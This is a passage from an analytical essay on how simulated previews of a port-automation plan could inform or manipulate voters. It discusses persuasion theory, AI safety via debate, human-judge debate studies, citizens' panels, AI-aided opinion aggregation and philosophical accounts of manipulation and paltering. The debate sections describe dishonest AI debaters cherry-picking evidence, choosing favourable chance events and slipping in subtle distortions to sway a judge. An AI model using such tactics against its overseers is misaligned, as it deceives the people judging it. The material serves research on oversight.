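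If residents can only choose between A and B, any fact that hurts A helps B, so the campaign for B will publish whatever the campaign for A hides. Residents don't have to notice what was left out. This check fails for facts that neither campaign wants to publish. If many residents would like plan C better than A or B, both campaigns do best by never mentioning it.

Competition can also defeat the vague but honest test that Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory allows. In the earlier example, the agency's test returned "safe" 87.5% of the time and left residents thinking that the risk of a bust was 20%, just low enough for them to accept plan A. Suppose the dockworkers' union, which wants A rejected, can test the "safe" cases again. It could design a test that shows no risk of a bust in about 5% of them and raises residents' estimate of the risk to 21% in the rest. Residents would then reject plan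 A in about 95% of the cases where they would have accepted it.

The agency could reply with another test of the 21% cases, and the union could test again. As long as residents are uncertain, the union gains from a further test when the risk is at or below 20%, and the agency gains when it is higher. The testing can end only when residents know whether a bust is coming. They then accept plan A in exactly the cases where it leads to a boom, which is 70% of the time.

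For this to happen, each side must be able to run the tests it wants. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, and identifies the condition that determines its effect. Roughly, each party must be able to add any information that the parties could produce together, whatever the others do. This condition fails if a union can't use the agency's simulator, which is a strong argument for giving opponents access to it.

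Disclosure also depends on the type of rivalry. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models parties that each reveal information only about their own proposal. They disclose more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. If the merchants test only plan A and the dockworkers test only plan B, residents will probably get vague accounts of both. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders in a laboratory experiment. The pair revealed more in total, but much less than everything, so real people may disclose much less than theory predicts.

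### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar contest between AI systems, to train them on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

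Their notation shows how an opponent helps. Let H(q, x) be true if argument x convinces the judge on question q. With a single adviser, the judge learns only that some convincing argument exists, or ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent, she learns whether some argument still convinces her after every possible reply y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). An agency that wants plan A can easily pass the single-adviser test, since four of the twelve honest port previews favour A. To pass the test with an opponent, it would need a preview that still convinces the judge after the union's best reply.

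Irving and colleagues tried a version in which the debaters, like the port agency, could select evidence but not falsify it. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, also a program. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

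That result required the liar to name its digit in advance. When the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already shown, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. For the same reason, each side in the port debate should have to say what it is arguing before it picks runs. But the experiment is a simple model of a public debate, and an image of a digit has a right answer, which a public debate may not.

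Irving and colleagues also found a problem with debates about simulated futures. If a simulation contains no chance events, a debater who disputes the result can ask for the state halfway through, say which half contains the error, and keep halving until the two sides disagree about a single step. The judge only has to check that step. If the simulation does contain chance events, a dishonest debater can choose how they turn out. Suppose a story about plan A has twenty turning points, each equally likely to go well or badly, and all of them go well. Each step is plausible, so reviewers who check one event at a time would approve the story, even though its probability is about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

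The opponent can respond with another plausible run that supports a different decision. Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest opponent could do the same to discredit a typical run, and they left the problem open. For the port, counting all the runs would settle most such disputes if both sides accept the ensemble.

### What experiments with human judges found

Researchers have since tested debate with human judges, usually comparing it with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views on the disease and an uncertain 4.7 points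 for sceptics (p = 0.2).

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance. Judging from the percentages, one group had only about 90 people and the other about 80, too few to be confident in the nine-point gap between their final scores. Debate did not reliably help when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a model can replace residents as the judge.

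Adding an opponent doesn't cancel the effects of presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 judges, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which a device swayed at least one of six language models, so rhetoric may have less effect on average. Only 30% of judges identified the side using the device, and those who did were less likely to believe that side.

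Speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If every leaflet prints the agency's future before the union's, residents may favour the agency's just because it comes first, so half the leaflets should print the union's first.

Honest debaters can also influence what people think about subjects outside the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a debater can make tiny, permitted distortions in each round that reveal more and more about a matter the judge was never asked to assess, without putting the verdict at much risk. In a debate about port traffic, both sides might be accurate while one picks examples that also make dockworkers look lazy. Holland and colleagues propose checking for distortions that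 persist across several rounds, which narrows the problem but gives the judge more work.

The experiments with people all used questions that had a correct answer. A debate could therefore help residents decide whether a fall in traffic would cause a bust, but there is much less evidence that it would help them decide how to weigh income against jobs.

### Blind spots and frightening futures

Irving and colleagues want debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies its opponent can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use the same model twice, as Carro and colleagues did. But two copies of a model have the same gaps. If the model rarely raises environmental consequences, neither copy is likely to point out that plan A could pollute the harbour. Using models from different developers may not be enough, since Fröhling and colleagues found that gap in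 models from both Meta and OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed-model panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. Judges in the minority on single-model panels gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). On mixed panels, they gave up a wrong answer more often than a right one (27.8% against 11.1%). The study tested judges, not opponents, and the mixed panels also had varied fictional backgrounds, so the result only suggests that an agency should mix its searchers. Dockworkers and harbour residents would add knowledge that the models may not have. A mechanical search through the simulator's assumptions doesn't rely on anyone's imagination, but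 it can't vary an assumption that the simulator lacks.

An opponent who looks for the worst plausible future will also find frightening ones, and people tend to think a future likelier once they have pictured it. A story about a port town in ruins could turn residents against a plan that would almost certainly succeed. The leaflet can print how often such a future occurred in the ensemble, but there is no such count for a future that the opponent built from new assumptions. In that case it is more useful to tell residents the break-even figure, which is that plan A is the riskier choice only if they think a large fall in traffic is more than 17% likely. They can compare that figure with their own judgement. The opponent of plan B should get a story of the same length and vividness.

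### Too many futures, and who decides what is plausible

Any plan fails in some future, so a determined opponent can keep producing futures in which it fails until residents give up or conclude that nothing is safe. The port would then stay as it is by default. The agency can reduce this bias by running the same search on leaving the port alone, which may also fail in many futures.

Limiting the number of futures from each side would help with fatigue. Carlsen and Talebian, who assessed existing sets of scenarios, note that a larger set may cover more possibilities but may also add redundancy. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate is working by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If her opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has failed. The agency could try this on a few hundred residents before printing anything. If their votes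 stopped changing after the third counter-scenario, a fourth would add little except reading time. If the votes never settled, the agency should say that the simulations are not enough to decide the matter.

The plausibility check is the hardest problem, because whoever defines the set Ξ can decide what the search finds. If the reviewers rule out any fall in traffic of more than 15%, the box that contains 240 of the 300 busts disappears. If they allow falls of 90%, the opponent can make plan A look disastrous. Developers of self-driving cars can check an invented scenario against recordings of real road traffic, but no such recordings exist for a region after its port has automated.

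The people who build scenarios may be too cautious. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, argue that sets of scenarios often stay close to what their makers regard as business as usual, or arbitrarily mix a few extreme futures with cautious ones. They propose generating sets that are as diverse as possible by a mathematical measure. They found that a set of storylines used in climate research fell short of this standard. With their method, someone must still decide which values each factor in the scenarios can take.

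The reviewers can make their standard harder to abuse by setting it before the search and applying it equally to good and bad futures. If they reject a 40% fall in traffic because no similar port has had one, they should also reject a boom that no similar port has had. The leaflet can also include the limits, so that a resident who remembers a worse slump can object. An agency could still choose reviewers who share its optimism about trade, so opponents need a say in choosing them.

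## Sharing control over what is simulated

Even when an opponent searches for futures in which plan A fails, the agency chooses the question, the plans and the simulator. It could let other people make some of those choices. Governments and researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly for public decisions that involved no simulations, but under each one somebody still makes important choices alone.

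| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who controls the information | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council | Residents chosen by lot | A parliamentary employee | An assembly of residents chosen by lot |
| Deliberative Poll | The organiser | An advisory group with members from opposing sides | The organiser |
| Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review | Campaigners who put a measure on the ballot | Both campaigns and outside experts | A panel of voters |
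| Polis | The organiser | Participants | Software that counts participants' votes |
| Several simulators | Whoever commissions them | Separate modelling teams | Whoever commissions them |

### A council chosen by lot

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of Belgium, has fewer than 80,000 people but makes some of its own laws. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*, a group of local politicians saw it as an ideal place to experiment with citizens' panels, and its parliament made them permanent in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses the topics. A parliamentary employee picks its members at random from people who have served on earlier panels, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). Other residents, also chosen by lot, discuss the topics in one to three assemblies a year, and the council follows up their recommendations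 with parliament, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*.

A council like this could replace "How fast should the port automate?" with "What should the port do for the region?", which would let the assembly consider plan C. The agency would struggle to fill the council with supporters of plan A. But the original proposal, newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), also made the parliamentary employee responsible for preparing each assembly's information and listing its experts. An official with those tasks could accept the council's question about the port and still decide which runs and metrics the assembly saw.

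### Briefings that opponents approve

In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue, and ask again. An advisory group drawn from different sides usually reviews the material first. In the port's case, merchants and dockworkers in the group would have to agree on the metrics, the baseline, the wording and the weights in any composite score. They would probably reject a leaflet that paired a run showing a boom under plan A with a run showing stagnation under plan B. The group would also need supporters of plan C, which both sides might prefer to leave out.

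Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such a poll educates only the people who take part. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review tries to inform everyone else as well. About two dozen voters, a representative cross-section of the state, spend five days on one ballot measure and then write a Citizens' Statement for other voters, as Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues describe in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*. They hear from both campaigns and from outside experts, but they can't change the measure or add an alternative to it.

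*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) concludes that people who read the panels' documents become better informed and can rely less on party cues. Gastil also found that reading one statement increased opposition to a criminal-justice measure, which passed anyway. A short text by two dozen strangers can therefore influence votes, and so can the people who organise and brief the panel. Some of the organisers commented on the design and analysis of *Building a More Informed Electorate* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015), which evaluated the reviews. Such comments can prevent mistakes, but they also give the organisers some influence over the evaluation of their own work.

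The Scholars Strategy Network reports that Oregon relied on private funding for each review, so donors could also influence which measures were reviewed. A Massachusetts bill proposed paying for reviews from the state budget instead.

### Open submissions

Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote anonymously on one another's. Its software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements on which the groups agree or disagree. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes how a project called Recursive Public used Polis to set an agenda for AI policy. Participants submitted and voted on statements, a language model summarised and grouped the arguments, and the result was a list of priorities. The project then held a more detailed discussion of one of them.

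The port agency could invite residents to submit futures in the same way. A former dockworker might ask what would happen if a storm cut the power to the new cranes, a scenario no economist had thought to simulate.

Open submission also makes it easy for an organised group to take over. Suppose the region has 30,000 adults and 1,000 of them take part, including 300 port employees whom the operator persuaded to join. The employees make up 30% of the participants but 1% of the adults. They could submit hundreds of cheerful futures and vote for one another's. Checking residency would not help, because the employees are residents. A random sample of 100 adults would include about one of them. The agency could therefore take suggestions from anyone but let a random sample of adults choose among the suggestions.

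### More than one simulator

The agency could also ask several teams to build their own simulators, as climate scientists do when they compare models from different institutes. Suppose three teams put the chance of a bust under plan A at 15%, 30% and 45%. A resident who will accept a risk of up to 20% then knows that her decision depends on which team is right. The agency would have to promise in advance to publish all three figures.

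Agreement among the teams means much less if they all used the same language model to play the people in their simulations. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated people with real survey respondents. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers between 3.7% and 7.6% of the time. Two simulated people matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time with GPT-6 Sol, and 51% to 93% with the older GPT-4.1 mini. Three simulations that use one model could therefore repeat one opinion three times. The agency should ask the teams to use different models and, where possible, data about real residents.

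### Who has a claim to a place

If 100 residents chosen by lot vote on which futures go in the leaflet and the five most popular win, the largest group could fill every place with nearly identical runs. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to avoid this problem when summarising people's written opinions, but does not test it on simulated futures.

They want the set of statements, called a slate, to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements in the slate, and each person is matched with one statement so that every statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down. The slate meets the condition if some such matching leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint if, for some statement and some rating θ, everyone in the group would rate that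 statement at θ or higher but rate their own matched statement below θ.

With 100 people and five places, each statement gets 20 people, so any like-minded group of 20 has a claim. Suppose the residents rate futures by how much they want voters to see them. Each gives a 6 to one kind of future and lower ratings to all the others:

| Future the group wants voters to see | Residents | Places the group can claim | Residents left over |
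|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A goes bust | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan A booms | 28 | 1 | 8 |
| Plan B stagnates | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan A pollutes the harbour | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The 42 residents can claim two places because one future covers only 20 of them, and the other 22 are enough for a second claim. Nobody has a claim to the fifth place, so it could go to a future that all 20 residents left over find fairly useful, such as a steady run under plan B.

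The condition protects groups less than it may seem to. If just one member of a group of 20 is content with the statement matched to her, the other 19 are too few for their complaint to count.

### How the method finds a slate

Fish and colleagues use a language model to predict how each person would rate a statement, based on what she has written, and to write new statements that a group would like. For 100 people and five places, the method works like this:

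1. Find a statement and 20 people for whom the lowest of the 20 ratings is as high as possible.
2. Put the statement on the slate and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would always meet the condition. Suppose 20 people would all rate a missing statement at 5 or higher. When the method set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement, with a lowest rating of at least 5. It must have chosen one at least as good, so the first person set aside rates her own statement at 5 or higher. The 20 people therefore cannot all rate their own statements below 5.

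The paper first appeared in 2023, and Fish and colleagues ran the trial reported in its current version in August 2024. They asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Another 100 Americans rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 raters to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Of these 100 raters, 84 had said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings. Only one had rated it below "well".

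A single request to GPT-4o for five statements did nearly as well, with 78 people choosing the top two ratings. So most of the success may have come from the model, or from many people holding similar views on the subject. Fish and colleagues also used those five statements to look for complaints about their own slate. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members, far fewer than the 20 needed for a complaint to count. This is encouraging, but they tested only five of the many statements people could write.

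### A version that allows for errors

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the method's fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words, and proves a weaker guarantee for when the model makes mistakes.

The word limit would suit a leaflet of simulated futures, because a longer story can attract more attention. In a 500-word leaflet, 20 of the 100 residents can together claim 100 words.

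The guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. Suppose its predicted ratings are off by up to one point, and the statements it writes get only 80% of the support the best possible ones would. To be sure of protection, a group then needs 25 people instead of 20 (20 / 0.8), and its members must rate their own statements more than two points below the level they would all give the missing one.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted through Polis about improving their city. On a scale from 1 to 6, PROSE had a higher average score than four simpler methods on all four datasets. On the Bowling Green comments it scored 3.54, and the next best method scored 3.06. On reviews of an obesity drug, its lead over two of the methods was not statistically significant.

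These scores are predictions by GPT-4o, the model that also wrote the statements. The researchers could not ask the people who had written the reviews and comments, so they used one procedure to build the slates and another for scoring. The two procedures' predictions were only weakly related, although both were meant to predict the same people's preferences. At least one must be unreliable, so the 2025 results are weaker evidence than the earlier ratings by real people.

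### From opinions to futures

To use this method for the port, the agency would have to ask residents how important it is that voters see each future before deciding, not whether they agree with it. Agreement shows how well an opinion statement represents someone, but it doesn't apply to a future such as a bust. If residents rated futures by how much they liked them, the leaflet would show five good outcomes.

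The model should also select runs from the ensemble rather than write new ones. When it writes a statement of people's opinion, those people can say whether it is right, but a future it wrote to please 20 residents might be one the simulator would never produce.

The number of places a future gets would then depend on how many people want others to see it, not on how likely it is. In the example, busts take two of the five places, although plan A goes bust in 30% of its runs. If 70 residents were worried about busts, they could claim three places, so the leaflet would still need to include the counts.

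### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues built another system for combining opinions, the Habermas Machine, to find one statement that a group can share. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picks one, which it can do even when the group's preferences form a voting cycle. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

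In experiments published in 2024, small groups endorsed statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, more than those written by human mediators, and were less divided afterwards. Tessler and several of its other developers assessed its prospects fairly cautiously in a 2026 paper. The model that predicts how people will rank the statements may be less accurate for those who don't write in standard English. The experiments had groups of at most five, and a statement meant to suit thousands could be bland. After members criticised its first statement, the machine also gave minorities more than their share of influence.

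For large groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the results. This would let people check each stage. But if 150 of the 1,000 held a view, most tables would have only one or two of them, so the view could disappear at the first stage.

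Residents most need a preview to show the futures that divide them, so common ground is also the wrong aim. The machine may be more useful for writing the question. Tessler and colleagues suggest it could report where a group agrees and disagrees, as an agenda for later discussion.

### Why losers might not accept the result

Lazar and Manuali accept that language models could help people find and discuss information, but want to keep them out of formal decisions. With a majority vote, anyone on the losing side can see how the votes led to the result. When a language model combines people's opinions, nobody can inspect or reliably repeat the steps, and an outsider might have manipulated the model, so the losers have little reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali add that a statement may win wide support just because it is vague.

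Fish and colleagues suggest a partial answer. Participants could vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's slate, and adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gives a large enough group a justified complaint. Residents could do the same with futures. Anyone could propose a run that was left out, and people could count by hand whether 20 of the 100 had a justified complaint. This would take time, but residents would not have to trust the model's predictions.

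Lazar and Manuali also argue that people in a democracy with open debate will propose a wide enough range of policies without a model's help. The port example partly supports them, since the dockworkers' union thought of plan C by itself. But the union could not make the agency simulate plan C, and giving it a say in what the simulator runs would have solved that problem.

Their doubts about the trials are harder to answer. Participants had little to gain or lose, and were probably more willing to compromise than people whose jobs were at risk would be. Tessler and colleagues raise the related problem that their machine assumes people are sincere. A merchant who favours plan A could ask for a wildly exaggerated bust so that voters dismiss the risk.

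### Taking part without much control

People can help make a preview and still control very little of it. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Ten managers from the city's energy and environmental company worked in two groups. Each group picked one direction for each of seven themes, such as who manages waste or how much energy costs, and a facilitator used ChatGPT to turn the choices into a scenario.

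Five of the themes had two possible directions and two had three, so each group could choose among 288 combinations (2⁵ × 3²), but only of trends that the same team had settled in an earlier workshop with the researchers. The managers listened to a presentation while the facilitator wrote the prompts. In one scenario, ChatGPT described a trend as good news when some managers thought it was bad. They noticed and discussed this, which is a good reason to let people question a draft before anyone publishes it.

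Six of the ten answered a survey afterwards, and they tended to agree that making a scenario had given them a sense of ownership (an average of 3.8 out of 5). Three of the six thought that a scenario they had worked on captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign that taking part does not bias people towards their own work. But each person had worked on one or two of the four scenarios. Among the five who said which ones, random choice would have produced about two such answers, so the result is almost no evidence either way. The study also had no comparison group.

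The sense of ownership is the more worrying result for the port. An agency could invite residents to choose among assumptions it had already picked, and many might leave feeling that the futures were theirs. To judge how much control people had, an evaluator should ask whether they could have changed the question, added an assumption or called an expert the organiser hadn't listed. A panel with these powers will still depend on experts for what it can't judge itself, such as how far port traffic could plausibly fall. It would help if each campaign, and the supporters of plan C, could nominate some of those experts.

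### People without a place

Methods that represent residents in proportion to their numbers can leave out important futures. In the example, only ten of the 100 residents wanted voters to see the harbour polluted, too few to claim one of the five places. With ten more they would get one place, but voters who saw pollution in only one future out of five might think it unlikely or unimportant. A rare or unpopular concern can still be correct. The agency could reserve one place for a serious harm that few people had asked about, and let the opponent who searches for bad futures fill it.

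Many of the people a port plan will affect can't take part, because they are children, haven't been born or haven't moved to the region yet. Tessler and colleagues recognise that a decision may affect far more people than took part in the discussion, and suggest digital tools could include more of them. This would help commuters and people in neighbouring towns, but not people who don't exist yet. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to speak up for them, and a similar official could propose futures for the leaflet.

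If the agency used a single language model to simulate these people instead of asking them what they want to see, the simulated people would probably agree with one another far more than real people do. The agency would also be choosing the assumptions behind their opinions.

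## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Knowing who controls a preview isn't enough to tell whether it informs people or manipulates them. A panel of residents could choose every run in the leaflet and still mislead their neighbours, and an agency that wants plan A could produce a fair leaflet. We probably can't settle the question by comparing the preview with a neutral one that gives residents the facts and has no influence of its own. Philosophers trying to define what is good for a person have looked for something similar, and their difficulties suggest that no such preview exists.

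### The search for a neutral preview

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if a person would have it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a process in which the person vividly and repeatedly pictures the facts that bear on her desires, drawing on logic, the science of her day and publicly available evidence. Brandt considered the process value-free because nobody tells her what to want. A consequence preview could be a tool for it. A resident would look at futures under both plans until her preference stopped changing.

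Velleman replied that the many ways of representing the same facts affect people's desires differently, and that none of them is the correct one. For example, a bust under plan A leaves 45% of working-age adults with a job. The agency could print that figure, draw a hundred people and shade 45 of them, show an empty quay, or let a simulated dockworker describe her last shift. All four would be accurate, but a resident who saw one every evening for a week might want something different from a neighbour who saw another. Showing every version would not solve the problem, because somebody would still decide the order and how much time each one got.

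The order matters even to someone with unlimited time. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's well-being by what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. To know several lives from the inside, she would have to live them one after another, and the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Plan B's steady growth might feel disappointing after ten simulated years of boom, but a relief after a bust. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could never compare them directly, and her separate judgments might conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limits full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A resident who had lived through all 2,000 runs might no longer care about the port the way someone with one life there does.

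Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices that change the person who makes them, such as a religious or a secular life. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others, unlike choosing an ice cream, changes what a person will be able to feel. To appreciate both lives fully, Rosati argues, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, doubts that Rosati has proved this and suggests that the full information theory could survive if it asked only for what the person herself is capable of knowing. That limit is sensible for a vote on a port, but it makes the choice of what to show residents more important, because the less a resident can take in, the more depends on what she sees.

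Peter Railton tried to avoid some of these problems by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The older selves in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a similar role. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that such an adviser needs standards for adjusting her own desires to someone else's situation. An adviser who has learned to love expensive wine might not recommend it to her actual self, who would enjoy it too little to justify the price. But to make that adjustment, the adviser already needs an idea of what is good for her actual self, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The designer of a simulated older self also has to supply an idea of what is good for the user.

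A selector who defines the right preview as the one residents would choose after proper reflection can't rely on the simulator to find it, because the simulator can't determine what counts as proper reflection. For example, it can't determine how much weight to give a gut reaction against a principle. Residents may disagree about this, and each may be mistaken about what helps her think. Asking what they would say after reflecting doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on how they reflected. Almost any procedure can win the approval of the people it has changed. People who spent a week with a preview full of booms would probably want plan A afterward, and might well say that the preview had opened their eyes.

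### How close a preview can come

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that a moderate position between left and right is still a position, and that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. In the port example, a leaflet that pairs a boom under A with a stagnant run under B exaggerates A's lead on average income, while one that shows ten runs of each plan in their true proportions shows that lead accurately. The second leaflet is closer to neutral, even though somebody chose average income as the metric for both.

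Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways of approximating neutrality. The port agency could try any of them:

| Technique | What the agency would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Publish no preview | Residents learn nothing |
| Avoidance | Describe the port without comparing the plans | It doesn't answer the question |
| Reasonable pluralism | Show every reasonable future | Somebody decides what is reasonable, and there may be too much to read |
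| Output transparency | Label each slanted run as slanted | The run can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Send everyone the same leaflet | The leaflet may be one-sided |
| Reflective neutrality | Match the futures to each resident's views | Residents see little that challenges them |
| System transparency | Publish the simulator's known biases | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
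| Neutrality through diversity | Let rival bodies publish previews | Some groups can't afford one, and the results may confuse people |

They rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only user control, but the agency could satisfy it by sending every household a leaflet that shows only booms. The agency can't send everyone the same leaflet and also tailor it to each resident, so it has to decide which kind of neutrality it wants.

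Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings and where they might come from, but they leave open who should decide what goes on it. In a small test of four models, they chose the technique they considered right for each kind of question and had GPT-4o, one of the four, classify the answers. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The models are now old, and when people checked a small sample of the classifications, they agreed with only 75%. Still, the test shows that researchers can compare how neutral models are once they have decided what to look for.

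If a preview's neutrality is always a matter of degree, choosing what to show can't by itself make it manipulative. Otherwise every teacher, doctor and journalist would be manipulating people whenever they decided what to mention.

### What makes influence manipulative

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. An honest preview can do that too, so an account of manipulation needs a further condition to tell the two apart.

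Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online technology in 2019, add secrecy to the definition of manipulation. They describe a manipulator as someone who covertly influences another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The target can't see what the manipulator is doing, as someone facing an argument or a threat usually could.

Other philosophers think a manipulator bypasses a person's ability to reason. Critics of this view describe a politician who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will conclude he is like them. This works only if the voters reason from what he says, but it still seems manipulative.

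Noggle treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is inappropriate. On this view, an official who privately finds a 30% risk of a bust alarming, but shows residents a leaflet meant to keep them calm about it, is manipulating them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and credits it with handling cases that defeat the accounts based on secrecy and on bypassing reason, but argues that it "fails where it matters most". Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes it as centred on the influencer. This creates a difficulty, because an official who sincerely thinks only a coward would worry about a bust could show residents the same leaflet without tricking anyone, since he thinks their calm is appropriate.

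The legal scholar Cass Sunstein focuses instead on the person being influenced. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This definition allows for degrees of manipulation, which suits previews, but people can still disagree about how much engagement is sufficient.

On all of these accounts, it is possible to manipulate someone without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as making a person doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. Another is to draw her attention to something she fears about an option and heighten the fear until she changes her mind. An opponent of plan A who dwelt on one family's ruin in a bust would be doing much the same, even though 300 of the 1,000 runs do end in a bust. As the entry acknowledges,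 people may disagree about whether some of the listed tactics are manipulative.

### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose average income in a region is 100 today, and a resident asks whether plan A could make the region poorer. An official replies, "In every run on our leaflet, average income rises to 140." That is true because he printed only the booms. He hasn't lied, but he has done more than leave out the busts, since he used a true answer to steer her away from them.

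Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues found that many negotiators would rather palter, or mislead with true statements, than lie outright. People who palter tend to focus on the truth of what they said, while those they mislead focus on the false impression. The targets judged paltering especially unethical when it came in response to a direct question. An agency that defends its leaflet by saying that every number came from the simulator may sincerely believe it has been honest, while its residents feel cheated.

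### Four displays of the port

The accounts give different verdicts on the same leaflet. Suppose the agency wants plan A and considers four displays:

1. **Booms only, rule hidden.** The leaflet shows ten booms for plan A, and eight steady runs and two stagnant ones for plan B. It doesn't explain how the agency chose them.
2. **Booms only, rule disclosed.** The leaflet is the same except for a note: "For plan A, we show only runs that ended in a boom."
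3. **Random runs, told vividly.** The agency draws one run of each plan at random and turns it into a story about the reader's own life.
4. **One good and one bad run for each plan.** The leaflet describes all four plainly but doesn't give the odds.

| Is it manipulation? | Booms, rule hidden | Booms, rule disclosed | Random and vivid | Good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No, if disclosing the rule is enough | Only if readers can't see how the story affects them | No |
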